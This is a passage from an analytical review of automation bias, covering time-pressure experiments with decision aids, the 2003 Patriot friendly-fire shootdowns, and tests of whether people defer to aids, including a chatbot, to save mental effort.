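errors per decision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ranking of missiles saves controllers ten seconds per decision. A wrong ranking raises their error rate by 30 percentage points, and a correct one does not make them more accurate, so g is zero.

| Reliability of the ranking | Extra errors in 100 decisions | Seconds saved in 100 decisions | Seconds saved per extra error |
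|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| 90% | 3 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 1,000 | 1,667 |

At 90% reliability, showing the ranking saves the controllers about five and a half minutes for each extra misdirected missile. If a correct ranking also reduced the error rate by 2 percentage points (g = 0.02), the extra errors would disappear once reliability r reached 0.30 / 0.32, or about 94%. Above that, the ranking would save time and reduce errors, so there would be no reason to hide it.

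However, the value of saving time depends on how much time the controller has. Saving ten seconds is worth almost nothing if she has ten minutes to redirect a missile, but if she has 20 seconds, it may determine whether she can redirect it at all. It is therefore better to count the decisions that would have been too late without the recommendation.

Suppose controllers miss the deadline in 5% of decisions without the ranking and 1% with it. In 100 decisions, the ranking prevents four late decisions. At 90% reliability it causes about three wrong choices, so it is narrowly worth showing if a late decision and a wrong one are equally bad. If a wrong choice is twice as bad, because the missile hits something it should not have, the three wrong choices do more harm than the four late decisions would have. At 70% reliability the ranking causes nine wrong choices, so it is worth showing only if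 a late decision is more than twice as bad as a wrong one.

Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, apply similar reasoning to icing. They suggest that a command display may be preferable when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even though she will sometimes take the wrong action. When she has more time, or when a wrong action would be very costly, they favour a status display. Sarter and Schroeder drew a stricter conclusion from the same experiment, that command displays should be used only if the aid is perfectly reliable.

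A designer could follow both parts of this advice in one cockpit by showing a status display while ice builds up and a recommendation only when a stall is imminent. But the recommendation would then appear when the pilot had the least time to check it, so h might be much larger than in a test without time pressure. The designer would need to measure the error rate under the time pressure pilots would actually face.

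## What time pressure adds, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

We can expect people to lean more on an aid when time is short, for two reasons. First, they may not have time to check it. A pilot who needs eight seconds to compare a fire warning with the gauges, but has to respond within five, can only obey the warning or ignore it. Second, even if she has time to check, doing so when she is busy delays her other work.

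Suppose, with invented figures, that a fire warning is wrong one time in ten, that a pilot loses 100 points by acting on a wrong warning, and that checking the gauges takes five seconds and always exposes the error. Checking then saves her 10 points on average, or two points per second. She does better to check if each second of her other work is worth less than that, as it probably is in level cruise. If a second is worth three points during a crowded approach, she does better not to check, although she will act on more false warnings.

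Time pressure could also have the opposite effect, because advice takes time to read. A message that takes two seconds to read uses less than a quarter of a nine-second limit, but almost half of a 4.5-second one. If the pilot can see the answer herself in that time, she may do better to ignore the message. An aid that she has to ask for help takes even more time.

People do worse on their own when they are rushed, so it makes sense for them to rely more on an accurate aid, and doing so is not necessarily a sign of more bias. An experiment shows that time pressure makes automation bias worse only if rushed people accept more wrong advice than their poorer grasp of the evidence would explain.

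### Replanning routes and strikes

Johnson and colleagues (2002) ran two experiments in which people had to change a military route on a computer screen after a sudden change in the surroundings. Participants worked alone or with one of three kinds of automation. One reduced the route's exposure to hazards, another kept it within limits on fuel and arrival time, and the third did both. The time limits ranged from 20 to 55 seconds in one experiment and from 20 to 125 seconds in the other.

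Automation helped most at the shortest time limits, and less as people had more time. A ready-made route is worth more to someone who barely has time to draw one, so this pattern doesn't mean that rushed people questioned the automation less. Participants were reluctant to change the routes that the most automated version suggested, even when they could have improved them a good deal. The partial aids led to more routing errors than either full automation or none, perhaps because people had to reconcile a route built around one set of constraints with the constraints it ignored.

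In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues measured how often people used an aid. Their participants, mostly MIT students, assigned Tomahawk missiles to missions, a planning task that comes before the in-flight redirection in Cummings and Guerlain's study. They could make the matches by hand or ask a rule-based program for a full set. The program's matches always obeyed the strict rules, such as which warhead a mission required, but were usually not the best available.

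Sixteen people completed the task twice, with five minutes each time. In the high-pressure version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the program more often were about twice as high in this version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans and the sequence of planning steps did not differ significantly between the two versions.

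However, the new orders gave people a second problem to solve as well as less time, so someone who normally asked the program for help once per plan would have asked twice in the high-pressure version without being more inclined to rely on it. The comparison would have been cleaner if the other version had also reversed the priorities but allowed plenty of time to respond.

The participants' own accounts support both predictions about time pressure. Some said they should have used the program when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they thought they could do better by hand, and most of them did not think it was worth the effort to learn. Relying heavily on the program worked well for one participant, who trusted it, accepted its plan, then improved one pair of assignments and got the best result under pressure.

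### Judging images against the clock

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*, asked people to screen X-ray images of luggage. Participants had either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image and worked with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In the first experiment, they saw the aid's advice before they inspected the image. In the second, they saw it after inspecting the image but before making a final decision.

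People did worse under time pressure whether or not they had an aid when the advice came first, but only people without an aid did worse when it came second. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly performed worse than the aid would have done alone. Deferring to it more should therefore have improved their results, but their results did not improve under time pressure.

An earlier study by Rice and Keller (2009) had found that time pressure can help people use an aid. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with ample time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The later paper varied both the time available and how hard the target was to find. Its results suggest that time pressure helps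 in this way only when the target is hard to find. People who spot an easy target at once have little need for advice, even when time is short.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested a simulated facial recognition system on 129 people. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. The faces then disappeared. After giving a first answer, participants saw the system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

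The system raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped more when people had seen the faces for two seconds than for ten. People changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds and on 14.8% after ten. But Hua and colleagues point out that people who make more mistakes disagree more often with an accurate system, so they have more chances to change their answers.

Their averages allow a rough correction for this. They imply that people's first answers were about 63% accurate at two seconds and 68% at ten. If people's errors were unrelated to the system's, people disagreed with the system on about 39% of pairs at two seconds and 35% at ten, and adopted its answer in about 45% of those disagreements at two seconds and 42% at ten. More than half of the apparent rise in reliance came from people disagreeing with the system more often.

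People did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but each person saw only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Seeing the system's wrong answer cut accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The time limit also applied only to looking at the faces. Participants could consider the advice for as long as they liked but could not look at the faces again, so the experiment measured how they weighed the advice but not whether they checked it.

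The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues allowed a more direct comparison, because the experts could look at the tissue and the AI's estimate together. A countdown limited them to ten seconds for half of the images. Their average reliance on the AI, measured by a variant of the weight of advice, was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a significant difference. But the AI led them to replace a correct first judgement with a wrong one equally often, in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

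Rosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, because the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely. By a rough test, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

The rise in reliance may also have been justified. When the experts worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI's typical error was between 10 and 15 points, then by the formula for combining two independent estimates, the experts should have given the AI 0.05 or 0.06 more weight under the countdown. The observed rise was 0.06. This rough calculation gives no sign that the experts under time pressure deferred more than they should have.

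| Task | Time allowed | What happened when time was short |
|---|---|---|
| Route replanning | 20 to 125 seconds | Automation improved performance more |
| Strike planning | Five minutes, or 90 seconds to replan | More calls to the program, no significant change in the plans |
| Luggage, advice first | 9 or 4.5 seconds | People did worse with and without an aid |
| Luggage, advice second | 9 or 4.5 seconds | Only people without an aid did worse |
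| Face matching | 10, 5 or 2 seconds | More changed answers, no significant rise in accepted errors |
| Pathology | No limit or 10 seconds | More weight on the AI, equally many correct judgements overturned |

The timing of the advice may explain part of the disagreement. In the face-matching task and the second luggage experiment, people formed a judgement before the advice arrived, and the aid made up for much of what they lost by hurrying. Advice that comes first competes with the inspection for attention, and may also lead people to stop inspecting sooner. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment with medical X-rays in which people who had an aid searched less of the image when time was short.

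### Two aircraft that the Patriot classified as missiles

In these experiments, a wrong answer had minor consequences for participants, and the evidence was on the screen for at least a few seconds. The stakes were much higher in a case Cummings discusses in her 2004 paper on time-critical decision support. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which she misdates to 2004, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. She says the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, and she treats the shootdowns as an example of automation bias.

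The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. Operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio signals, to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically. According to CSET, the Patriot can fire in two modes. In automatic mode, it engages a target unless an operator stops it, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but a person has to order each engagement.

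The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot classified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the Patriot's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming towards them. They received no IFF reply, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died.

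The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the failure of the Tornado's IFF among the contributory factors.

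The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk on 2 April. The Register (2004) reported that two Patriot missiles brought it down and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated both shootdowns, but its full report is classified. The public summary does not say how long the Patriot crew that fired on the F/A-18 had to decide, or what appeared on their screen and in what order. It also warns that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

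### How far automation bias explains the shootdowns

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and gave the order to fire themselves, so a ten-second veto does not describe that case. CSET also reports that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. In that mode the missile would not have launched unless someone acted on the wrong classification, so the short veto cannot be the whole explanation.

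It is harder to decide whether the crews showed automation bias, because that depends on what contrary information they could have used. The crew that shot down the Tornado tried IFF, but neither a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder nor an enemy missile would reply. The computer had also used the missing reply to classify the track, so it was not independent evidence.

The crew might also have discovered the mistake by watching the flight path for longer or asking the neighbouring battery what else was in the area. Either check would have used up part of their minute, and if the symbol was right, the missile was heading for them. With more time, an operator could have considered how plausible the threat was. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots during the war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

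With so many sorties and batteries, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and the rate per observation was far lower because up to 60 batteries could each observe the same aircraft. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements hit friendly forces, which matches two out of 11. If those 11 were all the engagements, no Patriot fired at a real anti-radiation missile during the war, and the only track that a battery engaged as one was the Tornado.

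An operator with a minute to act could not have worked this out herself, but her commanders could have prepared her for it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that 12 years of training had concentrated on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills officers needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied. CSET adds that army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and that critics faulted the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement.

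The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The links between Patriot, airborne radar and naval air defence were too weak to give batteries a shared picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

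Automation bias fits the last of these best, but it is only part of the explanation even there. Crews who follow a computer because they were ordered and trained to trust it are not taking a mental shortcut of their own. The shootdowns also don't show whether the crews would have deferred less with more time. No comparison group saw the same radar track without the computer's classification, and even without that classification, the crews would still have had an aircraft that did not answer IFF.

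### What a veto window can and cannot give

A veto prevents harm only if the operator can tell wrong decisions from right ones. In this hypothetical case, each of the 11 engagements above, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, goes ahead unless she vetoes it. The table shows the average results of four policies. The last policy uses an invented check that recognises 80% of friendly aircraft and mistakes 5% of missiles for aircraft.

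| Operator's policy | Friendly aircraft saved, out of 2 | Missiles let through, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Never vetoes | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes half at random | 1 | 4.5 |
| Vetoes everything | 2 | 9 |
| Vetoes according to the check | 1.6 | 0.45 |

Without independent information, vetoing more often saves more aircraft, but she still lets through 4.5 missiles for each one saved. With the check, she lets through about 0.3 missiles per aircraft saved. The improvement comes entirely from the information, which the veto lets her act on.

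The length of the window matters for the same reason. If getting an answer about a track from another unit takes 40 seconds, the operator can do it in a one-minute window but not in a ten-second one. Even a ten-minute window would not help if the other unit had no better information about the track. The operator also spends part of any window noticing the message, understanding it and reaching for the control, so the time left for checking is shorter than the window the designer set.

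Waiting can help even an operator who has nobody to ask, as long as the radar keeps collecting evidence and the computer keeps revising its classification. The Tornado might have survived if the crew of the Patriot battery had waited. But in the time it takes to detect that an aircraft is descending, a real missile may hit the battery, so commanders have to weigh the length of the delay against the speed of the threat.

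Switching a Patriot battery from automatic to semi-automatic mode protects friendly aircraft when the operator is too busy to respond, but leaves the battery exposed to missiles. It does not protect friendly aircraft when the operator responds promptly and believes the symbol on the display, as the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did.

Independent information and a human decision are also not enough if people misread the information under stress. CSET contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, a similar naval system whose crews the US Navy trains to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would.

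## People hand over decisions to save mental effort: the claim and its tests

The claim of cognitive conservation is that people use as little mental effort as a task allows, and so pass decisions to an aid when they can. It is a common explanation for failures to check that lack of time cannot explain. Students in Skitka's simulator needed only a glance to compare a directive with a gauge, yet those with an aid followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives. On this explanation, they often didn't check because even a glance takes some effort.

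Writers on automation often treat the claim as established. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for health-care staff, lists a tendency to choose whatever takes the least thought among the basic causes of automation bias and complacency. According to the article, this tendency is likely to matter more when tasks are complex, workloads are heavy or time is short. Cummings also relied on the claim in her 2004 paper, citing *Social Cognition*, a social psychology textbook by Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor, rather than a test with people using decision aids.

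### The cognitive miser and the motivated tactician

Fiske and Taylor's *Social Cognition* (1984) introduced the "cognitive miser", a person who takes mental shortcuts when she could work through the available information. The BBVA Foundation's profile *Susan Fiske* describes this as an idea about social life, where people often judge by whatever catches their attention. Fiske and Taylor recall in *Social Cognition evolves* that researchers in that tradition measured how long people looked at something and their memory of who said what.

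If people judge strangers hastily, pilots might plausibly accept a ready-made diagnosis of a fire warning. But the two tasks are different, so researchers still need to test whether pilots do this and whether they do it to save effort.

Fiske and Taylor later described people instead as "motivated tacticians", who use quick shortcuts for some judgements and careful thought for others, depending on their goals. Fiske studied dependence on other people as one such motive, and Taylor studied threat. The change matters for decision aids because a miser would neglect the gauges whatever the stakes, while a tactician would check them when a mistake could bring down the aircraft.

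The claim can also look better supported than it is because of how psychologists define their terms. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) define heuristics, or mental shortcuts, as methods that reduce effort. If automation bias is a heuristic, as Mosier and Skitka described it, then it saves effort by definition, whether or not anyone has measured the effort.

### When a check is worth its cost

The tactician's choice has a simple mathematical form. With r again as the aid's reliability, write d for the chance that a check catches an error, L for the loss from an error and c for the cost of the check, including the mental effort. Checking pays when

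(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator loses 100 points for an error and two points for each check, and that a check catches 80% of errors. If the aid is right 94% of the time, a check saves an average of 4.8 points (0.06 × 0.8 × 100), so it is worth making. If the aid is right 99% of the time, a check saves an average of only 0.8 points, which is less than the two points lost by making it. The operator should stop checking once the aid's reliability passes 97.5%.

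| Reliability | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Best policy | Errors that get through in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4.8 | 2 | Check | 1.2 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 2 | Don't check | 1.0 |

The better aid makes only a sixth as many errors, but almost as many get through as with the first aid, because the operator stops checking and so catches none. She is still better off. She loses 3.2 points per decision to errors and checks combined with the first aid and 1.0 with the second, and nearly all of that gain comes from not checking. An employer who bought the better aid to reduce errors would be disappointed, even though the operator had behaved sensibly.

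### Telling a bias from a sound economy

Moray and Inagaki argued in their work on complacency that an operator who misses an error was not necessarily careless, since she may have reasonably judged that a check wasn't worth the effort. A better test is to vary the harm from errors, the effort of checking and the reliability of the aid separately. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more when errors do more harm, and less when checking takes more effort or the aid is more reliable. If they check equally little however harmful the errors, the cognitive miser account describes them better.

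However, a person could check slightly more when the stakes rise and still check far too little. To judge whether she checks enough, an experimenter needs to measure c separately, for example by the payment she would accept to make the check or the loss in her other work while she makes it. Without that measurement, any amount of checking can be justified by assuming a suitable value of c. Even a pilot's failure to make a one-second glance that might have prevented a crash could be justified by assuming that the glance would have taken her a great deal of effort.

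Another clue is how confident the person is. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be about as sure of the answer as the aid's record warrants. If she is much surer than that, she has misjudged r. She may still save effort, but her choice rests on a false belief, and she might choose differently if told the aid's true record.

### Aids that sorted and calculated

Before Mosier and Skitka named automation bias, business researchers had begun testing a version of the claim. They had assumed that people with a computer to process data would analyse problems in more depth and so make better decisions, but studies of decision quality had not supported this. Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat proposed that people might be using the computer to work less, and published a series of experiments testing this between 1991 and 2000.

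Participants made choices such as picking an apartment from a list. The thorough way is to score every apartment on its rent, size and distance from work, multiply each score by the importance of that feature, and add up the results. With this additive strategy, a large kitchen can make up for a long commute. Elimination by aspects, the shortcut that some of the airline pilots used to compare routes, takes less effort, but a person may rule out the best apartment because its rent is ten dollars over their limit.

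*An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* (Todd and Benbasat, 1991) reports three experiments in which people chose an apartment with a computer's help. The computer took over parts of the work, such as calculating, remembering and keeping track of information, but did not recommend an apartment. The experimenters varied how much help it gave with each part, and found that people adapted their strategy to the aid in ways that reduced their effort. They concluded that researchers should no longer assume that people use such systems only to make the best decision.

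Todd's 1988 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, describes three such experiments that built on each other. People thought aloud as they chose so that he could identify their strategies. They had five or ten options in the first experiment and ten or twenty in the second. In the second, almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while people without it checked each option in turn against a set of minimum requirements.

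People might have wanted to save effort, or the aid might have been too weak to make the additive strategy practical. In the third experiment, Todd therefore gave more support to a strategy based on adding up differences between options, and less to elimination. There was some evidence that people would use the more thorough strategy once it became easy enough.

Todd and Benbasat also measured what people did with the effort they saved. *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (1992) reports two experiments in which people with an aid used no more information than people without one. *An experimental investigation of the relationship between decision makers, decision aids* (1993), from the same series, reports that the aid processed 25% to 40% of all the information. Since the total did not rise, people processed less of it themselves.

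### The objection that quality counts too

By 2000, Todd and Benbasat expected a thorough strategy to dominate a simpler one only if the decision aid ensured that it took no more effort. Taylor objects in *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy* that accuracy would then matter only as a tie-breaker between strategies that took equal effort.

Chu and Spires (2000) had made a related objection in *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice*. They argued that nobody can predict a person's strategy from effort alone, even when the aid doesn't change the quality of the decisions each strategy produces. An invented example shows why, with the last column giving the value of the decision minus the effort.

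| Strategy | Value of the decision | Effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Additive, no aid | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Additive, with aid | 90 | 20 | 70 |

A person who weighs both effort and quality chooses elimination without the aid and switches to the additive strategy with it, even though the additive strategy still takes more work. Under Todd and Benbasat's rule, she would not switch until the effort fell to 15. Taylor reports that Chu and Spires reanalysed Todd and Benbasat's 1994 data and claimed that a model in which people trade effort against quality fits better. *Information Displays and Decision Processes* uses the same trade-off to explain the influence of screen layouts.

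Taylor also cites earlier experiments by Bettman and Zins (1979) and Jarvenpaa (1989). When the layout of the information made a task harder, people in these experiments kept their accuracy up by spending longer on the task, rather than letting accuracy fall to save effort, as a cognitive miser would.

Todd and Benbasat's measure of quality has a further problem. They told people to choose an apartment as if for themselves, but judged the choice by how closely it matched the additive solution. Taylor points out that someone may believe firm requirements are the best way to choose a home. An experimenter would record that she gave up quality to save effort, when she thought she had saved effort and chosen well.

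Taylor's own experiment suggests that saved effort can also affect how reliable an aid seems. Seventy-two business students used the same decision tool but received different messages, meant to change how much work they thought it had saved them. Perceived savings accounted for 15.1% of the variation in how accurate they thought the tool was. If saving people work makes an aid seem more accurate, they will overestimate r and check too little. But both measures came from questionnaires, and students who already liked the tool may have rated it highly on both.

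These aids never gave a wrong diagnosis, so the experiments could not produce commission errors. They support the narrower conclusion that people do not automatically spend the effort an aid saves them on deeper analysis. A pilot given an engine monitor so that she has more time to think about the engines might not use the time that way.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The largest recent test, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), used modern AI and included some wrong advice. It consisted of three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and a small extra online sample, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in total.

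Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system, one that operates outside the head. They call adopting its answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it, as when using a calculator.

Each participant worked on seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people think the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10 cents.

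Most participants had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to the puzzle and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on puzzles where it was right and 14 points lower where it was wrong (Shaw and Nave's abstract rounds the loss to 15).

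The table gives the share of correct answers in this experiment and in a later one with money at stake, counting everyone who had access to the chatbot, whether or not they used it.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

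The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and people without it got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done about as well as that group, they would have got roughly two-thirds of the puzzles on which they adopted its wrong answers wrong anyway. Someone who worked through the notebook puzzle, reached 20 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would also count as having surrendered.

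Using the chatbot was also reasonable. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50% with almost no effort, slightly more than people scored on their own. People with access to the chatbot scored about 51%, averaged over its right and wrong answers. By the usual break-even calculation, access would have lowered scores overall only if the chatbot had been right less than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational", since another system may be better at the task.

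The confidence ratings fit less well with the idea that people made a well-informed choice to save effort. People with the chatbot were on average 77.0% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for people without it, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. They probably assumed that it was as reliable as chatbots usually are on short puzzles. Their behaviour might have been quite reasonable with an ordinary chatbot, but the experimenters had secretly supplied an unreliable one.

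### What time limits, payment and a taste for thinking changed

In the second experiment, 485 people could consult the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and some of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance on the chatbot. But people with the limit consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without the limit. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the limit made little difference to how often they adopted its wrong answers (72.3% against 74.6%).

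Shaw and Nave describe the chatbot as a buffer against time pressure when it is right. Among people who used it at least twice, a time limit lowered accuracy by about nine points on puzzles where the chatbot was right, compared with 14 points on the puzzle without a chatbot. But these people had chosen to use the chatbot. When Shaw and Nave combined all the experiments and counted everyone with access, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without a chatbot and with a correct one, so access did not protect people on average.

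In the combined data, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Under the time limit, successful rejections fell by about 12 percentage points, failed rejections rose by about eight, and adopted errors rose by only about four. In Shaw and Nave's model, time pressure did increase adoption of the wrong answer relative to successful rejection (p = 0.044), but the main change was that people who rejected the chatbot's answer were less likely to solve the puzzle themselves. Timed-out answers also counted as wrong.

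The third experiment gives the effort claim its best support. Some of its 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither money nor feedback. They also adopted its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it said. On the puzzle without a chatbot, their accuracy was 22 points higher, so the others could evidently have solved more puzzles than they did.

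Both changes fit the idea of the motivated tactician. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, because the same people received both. Payment raises L, while feedback teaches people that r is lower than they thought. If feedback caused most of the effect, the unpaid group's problem was a mistaken belief about the chatbot rather than a reluctance to think.

Even in the paid group, people adopted more than half of the wrong answers. The formula suggests this may not have been careless. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and paid participants solved 64% of puzzles by themselves, so a check was worth 0.5 × 0.64 × 20 cents, or about six cents, plus a small chance in the lottery. If a check took half a minute, that comes to less than $8 an hour, and some people would reasonably decline to think hard for that amount.

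Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys mental effort. If people consult a chatbot to avoid thinking, those who enjoy thinking should consult it less. In the first experiment, people with higher scores consulted it less and were more accurate when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, however, they were not significantly less likely to adopt its wrong answers. In the second experiment, need for cognition did not significantly predict either use or adoption.

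Across all the experiments, people with a higher need for cognition (those who enjoyed thinking more) were somewhat less affected by whether the chatbot was right. Trust in AI was a much stronger predictor of behaviour. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds ratio between right and wrong advice by 2.81, whereas each additional standard deviation of need for cognition reduced it by 17%.

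Shaw and Nave think surrender is more than a way to save effort. They suggest that a fluent, confident answer makes people less likely to notice that something needs checking. Their main results cover answers, chatbot use and confidence. None of these measures effort directly, so the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Puzzles and trained operators

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) considered whether differences in what people stand to lose from a mistake could explain why some studies of AI aids find automation bias and others do not. A pilot may die, for example, while someone paid a small sum to solve puzzles online loses almost nothing. They compared nine studies that had found the bias with four that had not, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

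Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The remaining three tested experts on realistic versions of their own tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own tasks.

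Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that lack of motivation may have caused much of the bias in earlier studies. Paid online participants want to finish quickly, and people with no interest in a task often do the minimum that will be accepted. This agrees with the formula, since a person who loses nothing from an error has no reason to spend effort on checking. The studies with the clearest evidence of effort-saving may therefore be a poor guide to how operators behave when they have a great deal to lose.

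But a count of 13 or 14 studies cannot separate the effect of motivation from other differences. The experts also knew more about their tasks, and most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict uncertain future events, which is harder than classifying something in front of them. The studies may also have differed in how accurate their aids were and how they defined bias. Experts can show bias too. Four of the 12 army pilots in Pritchett's helicopter simulator shut down the good engine, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment sometimes abandoned correct estimates.

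The formula does not settle whether operators should check more than puzzle-solvers. Operators have more to lose, and a trained pilot can usually check a warning by looking at the gauges, while a person checking a chatbot's puzzle answer has to solve the puzzle herself and may make the same mistake. But working aids are far more reliable than Shaw and Nave's chatbot. If an engine monitor is wrong once in 1,000 messages rather than every second time, the loss from an error has to be 500 times as great to justify a check that takes the same effort and is just as likely to catch the error. The loss is probably that great for an engine fire, but it may not be for the routine messages that make up most of a pilot's day, and she has to tell the two apart while she is busy.

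### Evidence that is hard to explain by saved effort

Skitka's experiment best demonstrates the errors, but it shows no sign of the effort saving that is supposed to cause them. If the students with the aid were saving effort, they should have found the work easier or tracked better with the joystick, but they did neither. Reading the aid's messages may have used up the effort they saved, and one overall rating could easily miss the effort saved by skipping a few glances.

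People also don't always skip a check when they could. Volunteers whose only task was to watch an automated engine system detected its failures very well. People who always saved mental effort would have rested instead. It seems more likely that the important part of c is the other work a check keeps someone from doing, which is nearly zero for a person with nothing else to do.

In the life-support task, people made slightly fewer of the necessary checks when the checks took longer, as the formula predicts. But in the electronic prescribing experiment, neither harder tasks nor interruptions made errors more common, although both should have given people more reason to save effort.

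The hardest result to explain as effort-saving is that some students in the life-support task opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. These students had already done most of the work of checking. They might have saved a little effort by not comparing the values carefully, but someone trying to save effort would have done better to leave the readings closed. Something else must have kept them from using what was on the screen, such as an expectation that the aid would be right.

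## Other explanations: the machine's authority, shared responsibility and trust

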